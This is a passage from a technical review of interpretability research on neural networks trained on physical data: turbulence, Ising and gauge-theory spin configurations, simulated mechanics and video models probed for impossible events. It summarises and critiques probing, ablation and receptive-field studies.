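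They divided the network into four stages and estimated how many independent features each stage used. The method splits a stage's activations into uncorrelated directions. If direction *i* accounts for a share $r_i$ of the variance, the effective dimension is

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i r_i \log r_i\Big)$$

Eight directions with equal shares give 8, while three directions with shares of ½, ¼ and ¼ give 2.8. The table shows the results for pictures of turbulent and chaotic flow, with three sets of weights.

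| Weights | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to separate turbulence from chaos | 7.5 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 24.4 | 51.3 | 91.3 | 42.1 |
| Random | 18.3 | 36 | 50 | 44.4 |

The pictures are complex enough to produce many independent features in an untrained network, but most of these disappear when the network is trained to recognise turbulence. Few remain in the last two stages, where features cover the largest areas. The small rise in dimension from stage 1 to stage 2 is unreliable because the stage 2 figure varied widely among the five trained networks. When the task was to distinguish cats from dogs, the dimension was much higher overall and at least as high in stage 3 as in stage 1.

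To find out what the classifier used, Whittaker and colleagues made artificial noise in which each wave had the same typical strength as in turbulence. The waves were otherwise unrelated, so the noise didn't reproduce the arrangement of real eddies. The classifier labelled every image of this noise as turbulence, with high confidence, and it always labelled noise made the same way from chaotic flow as chaos. Whittaker and colleagues present these results for one sample network, chosen because it was the easiest to interpret.

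Features that cover large areas add little for this task because the classifier needs only a rough measure of how strong waves of different lengths are, much as ImageNet networks can classify many photographs by texture. Subgrid networks have a harder task because they can't average over the whole picture as a classifier can. They have to predict a correction at every point, and that correction depends on where the eddies are.

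### The search for named structures

None of these studies matched units to vortices or other named structures the way Network Dissection matched units to lamps and aeroplanes. Lee and You came closest, but they didn't score their units against labelled vortices. The subgrid studies classified filters, and Whittaker and colleagues counted features without identifying them individually.

Other researchers have compared named structures with the parts of the input that most affect a network's predictions. *What explainable deep learning reveals about wall-bounded turbulence* (2026) uses convolutional networks that predict how a flow near a wall will change over a short time. It scores each part of the input by its contribution to the prediction error, and notes that this contribution differs from the part's causal influence on the flow.

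*Unveiling wing turbulence dynamics through explainable deep learning* (2026), a similar study of the flow over a wing, found that almost all of the important volume in one snapshot overlapped a known type of structure. The types were vortex clusters, streaks (long regions of unusually fast or slow fluid) and Q events (bursts that carry momentum towards or away from the surface). *Explainable deep learning reveals the physical mechanisms behind the turbulent kinetic energy* (2026) found that vortices were the least informative of the three types and overlapped less than half of the important volume in most of the relevant regions. All of these results concern the input, so they don't show whether a hidden unit represents any of the structures.

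Sparse autoencoders have given more direct evidence in other kinds of network. *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined a flow model that works on an irregular mesh. The autoencoder's features identified the points with the highest vorticity more accurately than simpler methods did. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports interpretable features in GraphCast, a weather model that passes information between points on a mesh covering the globe.

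*Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) reported less clear results for a general-purpose model of continuum dynamics, the physics of fluids and deformable solids. Some autoencoder features followed the interfaces in a simulation, while others looked like noise. These features combine many units, so a convolutional network could also represent vortices even if no single unit detects them.

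## Networks trained on magnetic spin configurations

Models of magnetism allow a stricter test than the turbulence studies did, because short formulas give the quantities that physicists would look for in each configuration. The turbulence studies had no exact score for whether a unit represents a vortex.

### Order and disorder on a grid

The Ising model is a simplified magnet. It is a grid of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1), and each spin interacts only with its nearest neighbours. The energy is

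$$E = -\sum_{\langle i,j\rangle} s_i s_j$$

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. A pair that agrees lowers the energy by 1, and a pair that disagrees raises it by 1. At temperature *T*, a configuration occurs with a probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$. Low temperatures therefore favour aligned spins, while at high temperatures the energy hardly matters and the spins point almost at random.

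The magnetisation *m* is the average of all the spins. The table gives *m* for three small grids. Their edges wrap around, so each grid has 32 neighbouring pairs.

| | Mostly up | Two bands | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | + + + + | + + + + | + − + + |
| Row 2 | + − + + | + + + + | − − + − |
| Row 3 | + + + + | − − − − | + + − − |
| Row 4 | + + + − | − − − − | + − − + |
| Magnetisation | (14 − 2)/16 = 0.75 | (8 − 8)/16 = 0 | (8 − 8)/16 = 0 |
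| Pairs that agree | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Average product of neighbours | (24 − 8)/32 = 0.5 | (24 − 8)/32 = 0.5 | (16 − 16)/32 = 0 |

In an infinite grid, the size of the magnetisation falls from 0.91 at *T* = 2 to 0.78 at *T* = 2.2, and reaches zero at the critical temperature, 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.27. The system is in its ordered phase below this temperature and its disordered phase above it. Magnetisation is therefore an order parameter, a quantity that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. It distinguishes the phases less clearly in a small grid. For example, the two-band grid has zero magnetisation, although most of its neighbouring spins agree.

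### What three hidden units compute

In *Machine learning phases of matter*, Carrasquilla and Melko (2016) trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units to classify configurations as coming from above or below the critical temperature. The layer was fully connected, so the network had no information about which spins were neighbours. The network classified 94% of new 10 × 10 grids correctly, and up to 99% of 40 × 40 grids.

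To explain this, they hand-designed a network with only three hidden units. Each unit sums all the spins with equal weights and outputs 1 if the magnetisation passes a threshold that depends on a small number *ε*. The output layer then combines the three results into a score for each phase.

| Magnetisation | Unit 1: *m* > *ε* | Unit 2: *m* < −*ε* | Unit 3: *m* > −*ε* | Ordered score | Disordered score |
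|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Carrasquilla and Melko then trained a three-unit network from random weights on 30 × 30 grids. After training, the weighted sum in each hidden unit was approximately a linear function of the magnetisation, as in the hand-made version. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the output depends only on these three units. But a linear probe could read this average from the raw spins without any network. The hidden layer adds the step from *m* to its absolute value, so that "mostly up" and "mostly down" count as the same phase.

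A further test fits this explanation. Without retraining, the network estimated the critical temperature of a triangular grid, where each spin has six neighbours, as 3.636, close to the exact value of 3.641. We would expect this from a network that uses magnetisation, since the average spin doesn't depend on which spins are neighbours.

### Local constraints in a gauge theory

Some phases have no magnetisation to detect. In the Ising lattice gauge theory, the spins sit on the lines of a square grid, and the energy depends on the product of the four spins around each small square. In the lowest-energy states, every square satisfies the constraint that this product is +1, which means that an even number of its spins point down. Lines drawn through the down spins from square to square then form closed loops, which can extend across the whole grid.

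The fully connected network could not distinguish these states from random ones. Carrasquilla and Melko replaced it with a convolutional network, which had one layer of 2 × 2 filters followed by a fully connected layer of 64 units. It classified all 10,000 test configurations correctly. It could have done so by checking the small squares or by detecting the loops, so they altered the low-energy states in two ways:

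- **Breaking the constraints:** they flipped one spin for every two squares, or one for every eight. This preserves the large-scale order, but the network now classified most of these states as random. Its overall accuracy fell to 50% and 55%.
- **Breaking the loops:** they cut states into four pieces and joined pieces from different states. This disrupts the loops but preserves the constraints everywhere except along the seams. The network still classified the results as low-energy states, with high confidence.

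The network therefore relied on the local constraints. Carrasquilla and Melko also built a simplified network by hand that checks every square and rejects a configuration if any constraint fails. This network was also 100% accurate on the original test, but it would reject the stitched states because constraints fail at the seams. The trained network accepted those states, so it must allow some violations.

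### Shrinking the receptive field

Wetzel and Scherzer (2017), in *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, found a way to obtain the formula itself. Their network processes small patches separately and averages the results, much as BagNets do for photographs. A small fully connected network then converts the average into a probability. The method has four steps:

1. Train the network to separate ordered from disordered 28 × 28 grids, using temperatures well away from the critical one.
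2. Retrain it with smaller and smaller patches until its performance drops.
3. Work out which quantities a network with patches of that size can compute.
4. Compare each candidate with the network's output, taken just before the final function that turns it into a probability.

The loss in the table is 0 for perfect, fully confident predictions and 0.693 for giving both phases a probability of one half.

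| Patch | Loss on held-out grids |
|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 0.0232 |
| 1 × 2 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 × 1 | 0.1886 |
| None (guessing) | 0.6931 |

Step 3 is easy for spins because they have only two values. Whatever function *f* the layers apply to a single spin, we can write it as

$$f(s) = \frac{f(1)+f(-1)}{2} + \frac{f(1)-f(-1)}{2}\,s$$

Averaging this over the grid gives a constant plus a multiple of *m*. The 1 × 1 network can therefore use only a configuration's magnetisation, and its output was perfectly correlated with the absolute value of *m*. For two neighbouring spins, the general form is $a + bs + cs' + dss'$. The only new term is the product $ss'$, whose average is proportional to the energy per spin. The output of the 1 × 2 network was perfectly correlated with this average but not with the magnetisation.

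No ablation is needed to show that the 1 × 1 network uses this quantity, because no other information reaches its output. The formulas describe only the restricted networks, though. The 28 × 28 network could also have computed the energy, but its much higher loss on held-out grids suggests that it learned something at least slightly different.

Wetzel and Scherzer also applied the method to SU(2) lattice gauge theory, a simpler relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force. Each link of its four-dimensional grid carries four numbers, (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*). The smallest patch that worked covered two sites along the time direction and contained 32 numbers, too many for the short argument above. They therefore trained a network on single patches and fitted a polynomial with 561 terms to its output. Four terms dominated:

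$$7.38\,aa' - 7.23\,bb' - 7.30\,cc' - 7.46\,dd'$$

If we treat the four coefficients as equal in size, the fitted formula is proportional to the Polyakov loop, the known order parameter. The unrestricted network's output also correlated strongly with the loop. This result is more impressive than the Ising one because the fit produced the formula without a candidate for comparison. The Polyakov loop is normally non-local because it spans the whole time direction, but this grid had only two time steps, so the loop involved just two links.

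### Why these tasks need so little depth

*TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument about one and two spins to patches of any shape. The result of processing a patch, averaged over the grid, is a weighted sum of spin correlators, which are averages of products of spins in a fixed arrangement. This is true for any number of layers. Extra layers with the same receptive field can change the weights but can't add a new kind of term.

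Their network has parallel branches with differently shaped filters, and training penalises the branches with larger filters more heavily. They applied it to measurements of an 8 × 8 array of atoms that behaves like a quantum version of the Ising model. Only the single-spin branch stayed active, and the network classified 99.1% of held-out measurements correctly with a magnetisation threshold of 0.387. This case was fairly easy because the network had to detect the atoms losing their initial alignment. For a second material model, the XY model, three branches stayed active, and each closely tracked one correlator. Filters larger than 2 × 2 were unnecessary for both datasets.

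Other results also indicate that the Ising task needs little network depth. According to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), *Smallest Neural Network to Learn the Ising Criticality* (2018) showed that two hidden units are enough to learn the transition. *Finite-size analysis in neural network classification of critical phenomena* (2023) compared simple networks with ResNets and found that depth did not drastically improve estimates of the system's behavior near the critical temperature.

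Coarse-graining is a natural candidate for a hierarchy here. Physicists replace each block of spins with a single spin, then group those into larger blocks, and so on. *Multilevel Generative Samplers for Investigating Critical Phenomena* (2025) describes successive convolutional layers as doing something similar, and cites Carrasquilla and Melko's finding about magnetisation. But their Ising network had one hidden layer and no convolutions, so the finding isn't evidence of what successive convolutional layers do. Computing magnetisation also doesn't require stages, since one average over the whole grid gives the same answer as an average of block averages.

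### Energy in successive layers

*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a layer-by-layer study. It examines a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, trained to classify 16 × 16 Ising grids. The researchers deliberately included ordered grids with large bands, like the one in the table. These grids can be classified correctly by energy but not by magnetisation, so the data favoured a network that uses energy.

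They correlated each unit's weighted sum, before the rectifier, with the energy and the absolute magnetisation. The first layer seemed to carry no information about either quantity, but the second layer carried information about both. In the fully connected layer, the correlations were about 0.99 for energy and 0.9 for absolute magnetisation.

The first layer could hardly have given another result, although the pattern looks like a small hierarchy. Before the rectifier, a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of spins plus a constant. Reversing every spin changes the sign of that sum but leaves the energy and the absolute magnetisation unchanged. If each configuration is as common as its reverse, the unit's correlation with either quantity before the rectifier must be zero, whatever the weights.

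The rectifier removes this obstacle. The edge filter (−1, +1) from the first section, followed by a rectifier, gives 2 wherever an up spin follows a down spin and 0 everywhere else. Summing these outputs in both directions counts the neighbouring spins that differ, which determines the energy. Manning-Coe and colleagues point out that if the grid is viewed as an image, magnetisation is its brightness and energy reflects the number of boundaries between light and dark. Both quantities would therefore belong at the bottom of the usual image hierarchy, even though they describe the whole system.

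Weinmann and Klopotek (2026) tested much deeper networks in *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*. They trained fully connected networks to compress and reconstruct 16 × 16 Ising grids, with 1, 4 or 16 nonlinear layers on each side of a narrow middle layer. The shallower networks learned magnetisation first, reproducing each grid as a uniform grey of roughly the right brightness. Clusters of spins appeared later, in increasingly fine detail, and only then did the energy become more accurate. This progression from large to small scales happened over training time, not across layers. The deepest networks often failed to learn either magnetisation or energy and gave the same output for every grid. They lacked shortcut connections and normalisation, which usually make deep networks easier to train, so the failure doesn't show that depth is useless for this data.

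*Mechanistic Interpretability and Causal Feature Steering of Neural Quantum States* (Qi and Earls, 2026) gives the best evidence that a larger network uses such quantities. It studies transformers that represent the quantum state of a chain of 40 spins by assigning a probability and a phase to each configuration. Training only minimised the energy, but a sparse autoencoder on the final layer found a feature whose correlation with the magnetisation was 0.99 in the disordered phase. In the ordered phase, another feature had a correlation of −0.97 with the average product of spins half a chain apart. An untrained transformer had no such features.

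Qi and Earls then made each feature stronger or weaker. The corresponding quantity in the network's predictions changed smoothly, while the energy changed by less than 0.02%. The product of distant spins is harder to obtain from the input than magnetisation, so it would be a good test of whether the network computes simple quantities first. But Qi and Earls examined only the last layer and left a layer-by-layer analysis to future work.

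## Networks trained on simulated mechanics

A pendulum or a pair of colliding bodies obeys short equations, so we know in advance which variables a network might form, such as the frequency of a spring, the energy of a pendulum or the contact between two grains. These variables are also easy to calculate from a few positions and velocities, so a successful probe is weaker evidence that the network formed them than it would be for a network trained on photographs.

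### A narrow layer that has to answer questions

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) built SciNet, a network with a very narrow middle layer. An encoder compresses a series of observations into a few numbers in that layer. A decoder receives only those numbers and a question, such as where a pendulum will be after seven seconds, and outputs the answer.

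| System | Observations | Units in the middle layer | What the units encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | 50 positions over five seconds | 3 | Damping, spring constant, nothing |
| Free particle hitting one on a rotating rod | Positions of both before the collision | 1 | Total angular momentum |
| Sun and Mars seen from Earth | Two angles | 2 | Mixtures of the angles of Earth and Mars seen from the Sun |

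The simulated pendulums differed only in their damping and their spring constant, which largely sets the frequency. One unit's activation changed almost linearly with the damping and another's with the spring constant, while the third's stayed nearly constant. On average, the predicted positions were off by no more than 2% of the starting amplitude.

### What the narrow layer forces

The collision example shows how much the experiment's design determines what the network learns. With masses and rod length set to 1, the angular momentum is $J = \omega - v$, where $\omega$ is the rod's rate of rotation and $v$ is the free particle's horizontal velocity. The collision conserves $J$, so the rod's new rate is $\omega' = J + v'$, where $v'$ is the particle's new velocity. The question includes the particle's path after the collision, which gives $v'$. A rod turning at 2 with $v = -1$ and a rod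 turning at 1 with $v = -2$ both have $J = 3$, so the same question has the same answer in both cases. The one unit in the middle layer has to encode $J$, or a rescaled version of it, because the decoder can't answer correctly without $J$ and needs nothing else from the observations.

The pendulum's spring constant and damping vary, so the layer needs at least two active units. Its width doesn't force each unit to encode only one of these quantities. Iten and colleagues encouraged that separation by penalising statistical dependence between units and by sampling the two quantities independently. They left data with correlated parameters to future work.

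For the planetary data, Iten and colleagues added a further restriction, which was that the network could update its middle layer only by adding a constant each week. This favours angles measured from the Sun, which grow steadily on the simulation's circular orbits, by about 6.9 degrees a week for Earth and 3.7 for Mars. Mars's angle as seen from Earth can't be tracked this way because the planet sometimes appears to move backwards. Any weighted sum of two steadily growing angles also grows steadily, which explains why the units encoded mixtures of the two. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) used the same planetary set-up and also found mixtures. It notes that SciNet's result assumes hidden variables that change at a constant rate.

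SciNet therefore shows that a network can learn a textbook variable when that variable is the most compact summary of the observations that is sufficient to answer the question. The decoder is almost guaranteed to use the variable, since it has no other information about the observations. However, the designers chose the depth at which the variable appears. In an ordinary network, wide layers could carry the raw positions all the way to the output, so finding energy or frequency at a particular layer would be better evidence of what training produces when the architecture doesn't force it.

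### Frequency in small transformers

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, looked for such a variable in 25 transformers with one to five layers and no designed bottleneck. Each network received a series of positions and velocities for a weight on a spring and predicted the next pair. Without damping, the exact rule is

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos ft & \tfrac{1}{f}\sin ft \\ -f\sin ft & \cos ft \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ v \end{pmatrix}$$

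Here $f$ is the frequency in radians per second and $t$ is the time step. If $f = 2$ and the step is a quarter of a cycle, the matrix turns a position of 1 and a velocity of 4 into a position of 2 and a velocity of −2. The frequency and step vary between series, so a network has to infer their effect from the earlier points.

Kantamneni and colleagues considered one exact method and two approximate ones, each of which requires a different matrix. Linear probes could read all three matrices, with best scores of 0.84 for the exact one and 0.66 and 0.67 for the others, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers replaced activations with ones calculated from the exact matrix alone, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing the average, compared with 11 for each approximate matrix. Calculating the activations for a different time step or frequency changed the predictions accordingly.

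The replacement experiment tests whether the network uses the matrix, although doing better than a guess is a weak standard. Probes may be able to read the approximate matrices only because these depend on the same frequency and step as the exact one. To check this, the researchers made artificial activations from the exact matrix and found similar probe scores for the two approximate ones. With damping, the evidence was much weaker. The best probe score for the exact matrix fell to 0.54, and the matrix explained at most 16% of the variance in a layer's activations, down from 78%.

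### Why a pendulum conserves energy

A prediction network needs the frequency of a spring, but it may not need the energy of a pendulum. Take a pendulum of unit mass and length at angle $\theta$ from the vertical, with angular velocity $\omega$. It obeys

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \omega, \qquad \frac{d\omega}{dt} = -g\sin\theta$$

Its energy is the kinetic part plus the part due to height, $H = \tfrac12\omega^2 - g\cos\theta$. Differentiating and substituting the two equations gives

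$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \omega\frac{d\omega}{dt} + g\sin\theta\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -g\,\omega\sin\theta + g\,\omega\sin\theta = 0$$

So the energy never changes. Here is a pendulum released from the horizontal, with $g = 1$:

| Angle | Speed | Kinetic part | Height part | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60° | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0° | 1.41 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Over a short step $\Delta t$, the angle changes by about $\omega\,\Delta t$ and the angular velocity by about $-g\sin\theta\,\Delta t$. A network can calculate both changes from $\theta$ and $\omega$ without calculating $H$.

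### Energy that a probe can read

In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested whether networks use conserved quantities. They trained small networks, each with fewer than 100,000 weights, to predict the next state of six systems, including a pendulum, an electrical circuit, orbiting bodies and a wave. Most of the networks were fully connected, but for the pendulum they also trained a recurrent network and a transformer.

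They first fitted a linear probe for the conserved quantity. Then, as Sanghavi did with pairs of photographs, they replaced one state's component along the probe's direction with another state's and ran the network for one step. The score $\tau$ is the correlation between the change in the output and the difference in the conserved quantity between the two states. It is near 1 if the output follows the swapped value and near 0 if the two are unrelated. They repeated the test with a new output network, or head, trained on the same frozen activations to output the conserved quantity or something equivalent. For the pendulum, the target was the largest angle it reaches, which depends only on its energy.

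| System and quantity | Probe score (R²) | τ, predicting the next state | τ, new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Circuit, energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Central force, angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Kepler orbit, energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |

R² is the share of the variation that the probe accounts for. Liao and Cao conclude that the networks represent energy but don't use it to predict the next state.

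The probe score is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. A pendulum's state is only two numbers, and a layer of nonlinear units with random weights could already make a smooth function of those numbers easy for a probe to read. The controls, shuffled labels and random directions, don't test for this, but probing an untrained copy of the network would.

A $\tau$ near zero could also result from effects that cancel. The test follows one coordinate of the predicted state. If that coordinate is angular velocity, more energy makes it more positive when the pendulum swings one way and more negative when it swings the other. The correlation averaged over both directions could therefore be zero even if the network used energy. Calculating the energy of the predicted state after each swap would avoid this problem.

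Still, the conclusion is plausible because the task doesn't require information about energy, and it fits the behaviour of other networks. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports that a network can approximate the motion of objects while violating energy conservation. In trajectories from a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, the energy fluctuated 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true trajectories. True energy hardly fluctuates, though, so even modest errors produce a very large ratio.

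### How far the objective decides

Liao and Cao attribute the contrast between the two $\tau$ columns to the training objective. But for the second column they only added a head and trained it to output the quantity, without retraining the network. A linear head would respond to a swap along its own direction by construction, much as Sanghavi's distance probe had to fail once its direction was removed. The high scores are therefore mostly evidence that the quantity is readable. A more conservative estimate reduces the pendulum's score from 0.97 to 0.17, although the central-force score remains 0.73.

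The wave experiment gives better evidence because the researchers compared networks trained for different tasks. A probe for energy scored only 0.13 in a network trained to predict the wave's next state, but 0.99 in one trained to output an energy-related target. The objective therefore affected what the layer contained, not just what a later head did with it. Energy was barely readable in the wave predictor, so that network isn't an example of energy being readable but unused.

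In a pendulum predictor with a two-unit bottleneck, the narrow layer held the pendulum's state, and a probe for energy scored about 0.003. SciNet's one-unit layer, by comparison, held angular momentum because answering the question required it. A narrow layer holds the information needed for its task, whether or not that is a conserved quantity.

Momentum is harder to test because it is a weighted sum of velocities, and the network outputs velocities. Swapping momentum can therefore change the output even if the network never uses momentum itself. Liao and Cao set these cases apart for that reason. They report a $\tau$ of −1.02 for two bodies on a spring, but a correlation cannot be below −1, and the paper gives −0.69 elsewhere, so the magnitude is unreliable.

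They also trained twelve models on a task with a misleading shortcut. The relevant quantity was perfectly readable in all twelve, but six failed when the shortcut stopped working. The difference between the two $\tau$ scores correlated at 0.97 with accuracy on the changed data. Since the models fell into two groups, one relying on the shortcut and one not, that correlation mostly reflects the difference between the groups.

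### Learning to resolve collisions

In physics, magnetic susceptibility is how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a small change in the surrounding field. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, apply the idea to training. They ask how a network's error would respond to a small change in the data, averaging over many copies with slightly altered weights. The averaging favours copies that have low error and stay close to the original:

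$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\,\mathbb{E}_w[\phi(w)]$$

Here $\phi(w)$ is the error with weights $w$, $h$ is the size of the change in the data, and $n\beta$ sets how strongly the averaging favours low error. To shift the data towards collisions, they multiply the weight of each state by $e^{h\psi}$, where $\psi$ is the total collision force. With $h = 0.1$, a state with a force of 10 counts 2.7 times as much as one with no collisions. If $\chi$ is positive, a slight shift towards collisions would raise the average error; if $\chi$ is negative, the shift would lower it.

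A four-layer transformer was trained to predict the motion of 64 grains in a box. Grains that overlap repel each other with a force proportional to the overlap, plus damping. The network outputs an acceleration for each grain, and a fixed formula adds gravity and calculates the new velocity and position. The correct output is therefore zero for a grain that touches nothing, so nearly everything the network has to learn concerns contact.

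When the researchers varied only the weights of the attention heads, the susceptibility was positive early in training, then turned negative as the error on colliding grains fell rapidly. The susceptibility stayed flat when they varied all the weights.

This links the new ability to the attention heads, but the architecture already made that link likely, because a grain can receive information about another grain only through attention. The falling error already shows when the ability emerged. Hitchcock and colleagues have some independent support for the measure from an experiment on grids of filled and empty sites, where susceptibilities correctly predicted which training data would help a network learn faster. They did not systematically study how much their results depend on the sampling settings.

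The collision result gives the order in which abilities appear during training, but an ability that appears late could depend on any of the four layers. The researchers could use the same method to study depth by varying the attention heads of one layer at a time.

### Will the tower fall?

In *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016) trained convolutional networks on pictures of simulated towers of two to four blocks to predict whether each tower would fall. One of the networks, PhysNet, also predicted where the blocks would end up.

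| Method | Accuracy, simulated towers | Accuracy, real towers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout from pixels | 52.9% | 49.3% |
| Linear readout from GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet | 65.8% | 62.5% |
| GoogLeNet retrained on towers | 86.5% | 69.0% |
| PhysNet | 89.1% | 66.7% |

PhysNet did better than ten human subjects on simulated towers and about as well as they did on real ones. Lerer and colleagues describe the lower layers as perceiving the arrangement of the blocks and the upper layers as capturing the physics. This would be a clear hierarchy, but they didn't probe or ablate any layer to test it.

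The second row of the table comes closest to showing whether the network's features encode physical properties. Stability was only partly readable from features learned on photographs. Retraining adjusted the whole network, so the improvement can't be traced to particular layers. The researchers also ran occlusion tests like those of Zeiler and Fergus. In one example, the prediction changed only when a grey patch covered the unstable joint between two blocks. Such tests can't show whether any unit represents contact, balance or a centre of mass.

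### Results by layer

Most of these studies can't say at what depth a variable appears.

| Study | What it reports about depth |
|---|---|
| Iten and colleagues | The middle layer only |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Probes at each depth, mostly summarised by the best score |
| Liao and Cao | Mainly the most readable layer in small networks; two depths in a large one |
| Hitchcock and colleagues | Nothing by layer, only by training step |
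| Lerer and colleagues | Nothing by layer |

The large network Liao and Cao examined is Poseidon-B, a published model of fluid flow with 158 million weights. They compared its deepest encoder layer with a later layer near the output. Kinetic energy was readable at both, with R² of 0.85 and 0.94, but swapping it had almost no effect on the prediction at either. The total velocity in one direction was almost perfectly readable at both layers, but its effect on the output was larger at the later one, with $\tau$ rising from 0.06 to 0.36. As with momentum, this is probably because the total is a sum of the model's outputs.

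*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) examines depth more fully, using probes to look for the gravitational force in every block of a 109-million-weight transformer trained to predict orbits. A small nonlinear probe did better than a linear one in the early blocks. The linear probe improved with depth and peaked at block 9, with a correlation of 0.91 on orbits unlike those in training, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw input.

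This fits a ranking by derivation, since force follows from position through the inverse-square law. A simpler possibility is that the network never applies this law and the linear probe computes force from the positions. For a planet of fixed mass, force is proportional to acceleration, which, like velocity, is approximately a weighted sum of successive positions. A linear probe can therefore recover the components of the force once a late block contains the predicted next position and the two before it. Internò and colleagues didn't change the force representation to test whether the predicted orbit would also change.

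Their result also bears on an earlier finding by Vafa and colleagues (2025), who retrained an orbit model to output force in *What has a foundation model found?* and found no sign of Newton's law. When Internò and colleagues repeated this retraining, the correlation with the true force fell to 0.05. They argue that the retraining erased information the network already had, partly because every retraining example used the same star mass. Both findings can be true if force is readable in the original network but the network doesn't use it when learning a new task.

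The best evidence on the depth at which contact becomes readable comes from a video generator. *RigidBench* (2026) probed the model Wan for the simulated state of individual objects and found that position and contact were both linearly readable from the first block, while velocity remained only weakly readable. A hierarchy from objects to interactions would put contact later than position, but contact is often visible in a single frame, so reading it early may require little more than detecting that two objects' outlines meet. The direction of the contact, which depends on the objects' geometry, was much harder to read.

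## The depth at which video models detect impossible events

Unlike the networks in the previous section, which learned from simulations with known equations, video encoders learn from ordinary footage with no labels for speed, force or contact. Several groups have tested whether these models can distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and at what depth they do so. The most detailed study found a sharp rise in accuracy about a third of the way through the network. Other studies found the strongest signal later, and one found almost the same accuracy in the first layer as in the best layer.

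### Predicting the hidden parts of a video

A video encoder converts a clip into vectors that other programs can use. The two families researchers have probed most, V-JEPA and VideoMAE, are transformers, so attention can connect any two parts of a clip from the first layer. In the experiments on V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, the model divides 16 frames of 224 × 224 pixels into 1,568 pieces (8 × 14 × 14). Each piece covers 16 × 16 pixels in two successive frames, so the clip has eight time steps.

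During training, the model predicts a hidden part of each clip from the rest. VideoMAE predicts the missing pixels. V-JEPA predicts the vectors that a slowly updated copy of its encoder produces for the missing part. These vectors can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. V-JEPA 2 learned from about a million hours of internet video and a million images. Neither method uses labels for which events are possible.

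The tests of whether video models detect impossible events come from research on infants. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes one in which a board hides a glass of water and then moves towards it. Many six-month-olds are surprised if the board keeps going as though the glass weren't there. The IntPhys benchmark applies this idea to computer-generated clips. In the impossible clips, an object vanishes, changes shape while out of view, or jumps from one place to another. Each has a matching possible clip with the same setting, so the look of the scene doesn't reveal which clip is impossible. The public labelled set has 180 possible and 180 impossible clips.

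Researchers can run the test by checking whether V-JEPA's prediction error, or "surprise", is larger for the impossible clip. This needs no labels, but it gives only one result for the whole model. To compare layers, researchers train a probe on each one to classify clips as possible or impossible.

### A rise at one third of the depth

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, averaged the vectors in each layer and trained a linear probe on the result to detect impossible events. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near chance (50%) in the early layers. It rose to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network (around layer 8 in the 24-layer version), peaked in the middle and fell towards the output. The pattern was the same whether objects vanished, changed shape or jumped.

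The largest VideoMAE-v2 model also showed the rise, but smaller ones did not. So transformers trained on video don't always develop this pattern.

As another check on the decline towards the output, Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on each layer's vectors in V-JEPA 2 and measured its surprise. The middle layers gave better results than the final ones. Layer 0 also did well, even though a linear probe could read almost nothing from its vectors. The predictor is itself a network, so it can compute what the layer has not yet computed.

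Such a curve could also appear if every property became easier to read in the middle of the network. Joseph and colleagues therefore probed the same model for the number of objects in a scene, the category of a still image and the type of everyday action in a clip. None of these showed a sharp rise one third of the way through the network, but a probe that detected whether a clip's frames were in the wrong order did.

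These controls rule out a general effect of depth, but the last one also weakens the link between the transition and physics. Frames in the wrong order make objects jump, as objects do in some of the impossible clips. The transition could therefore be the depth at which the model compares moments across the clip, which would help with both tasks even if the model represented no physical rule.

### Suppressing local attention

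Most attention heads outside the transition layers had similar ranges. In the transition layers, some heads attended mainly to pieces nearby in space and time, while others had a long range. To test whether the local attention mattered, Joseph and colleagues zeroed the weights between nearby pieces in these layers only and rescaled the remaining weights. They then probed for the direction of a moving ball, for impossible events and for ImageNet categories.

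| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | Impossible events | ImageNet categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 7 patches apart | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 3 time steps apart | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Up to 3 patches or 1 time step apart | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

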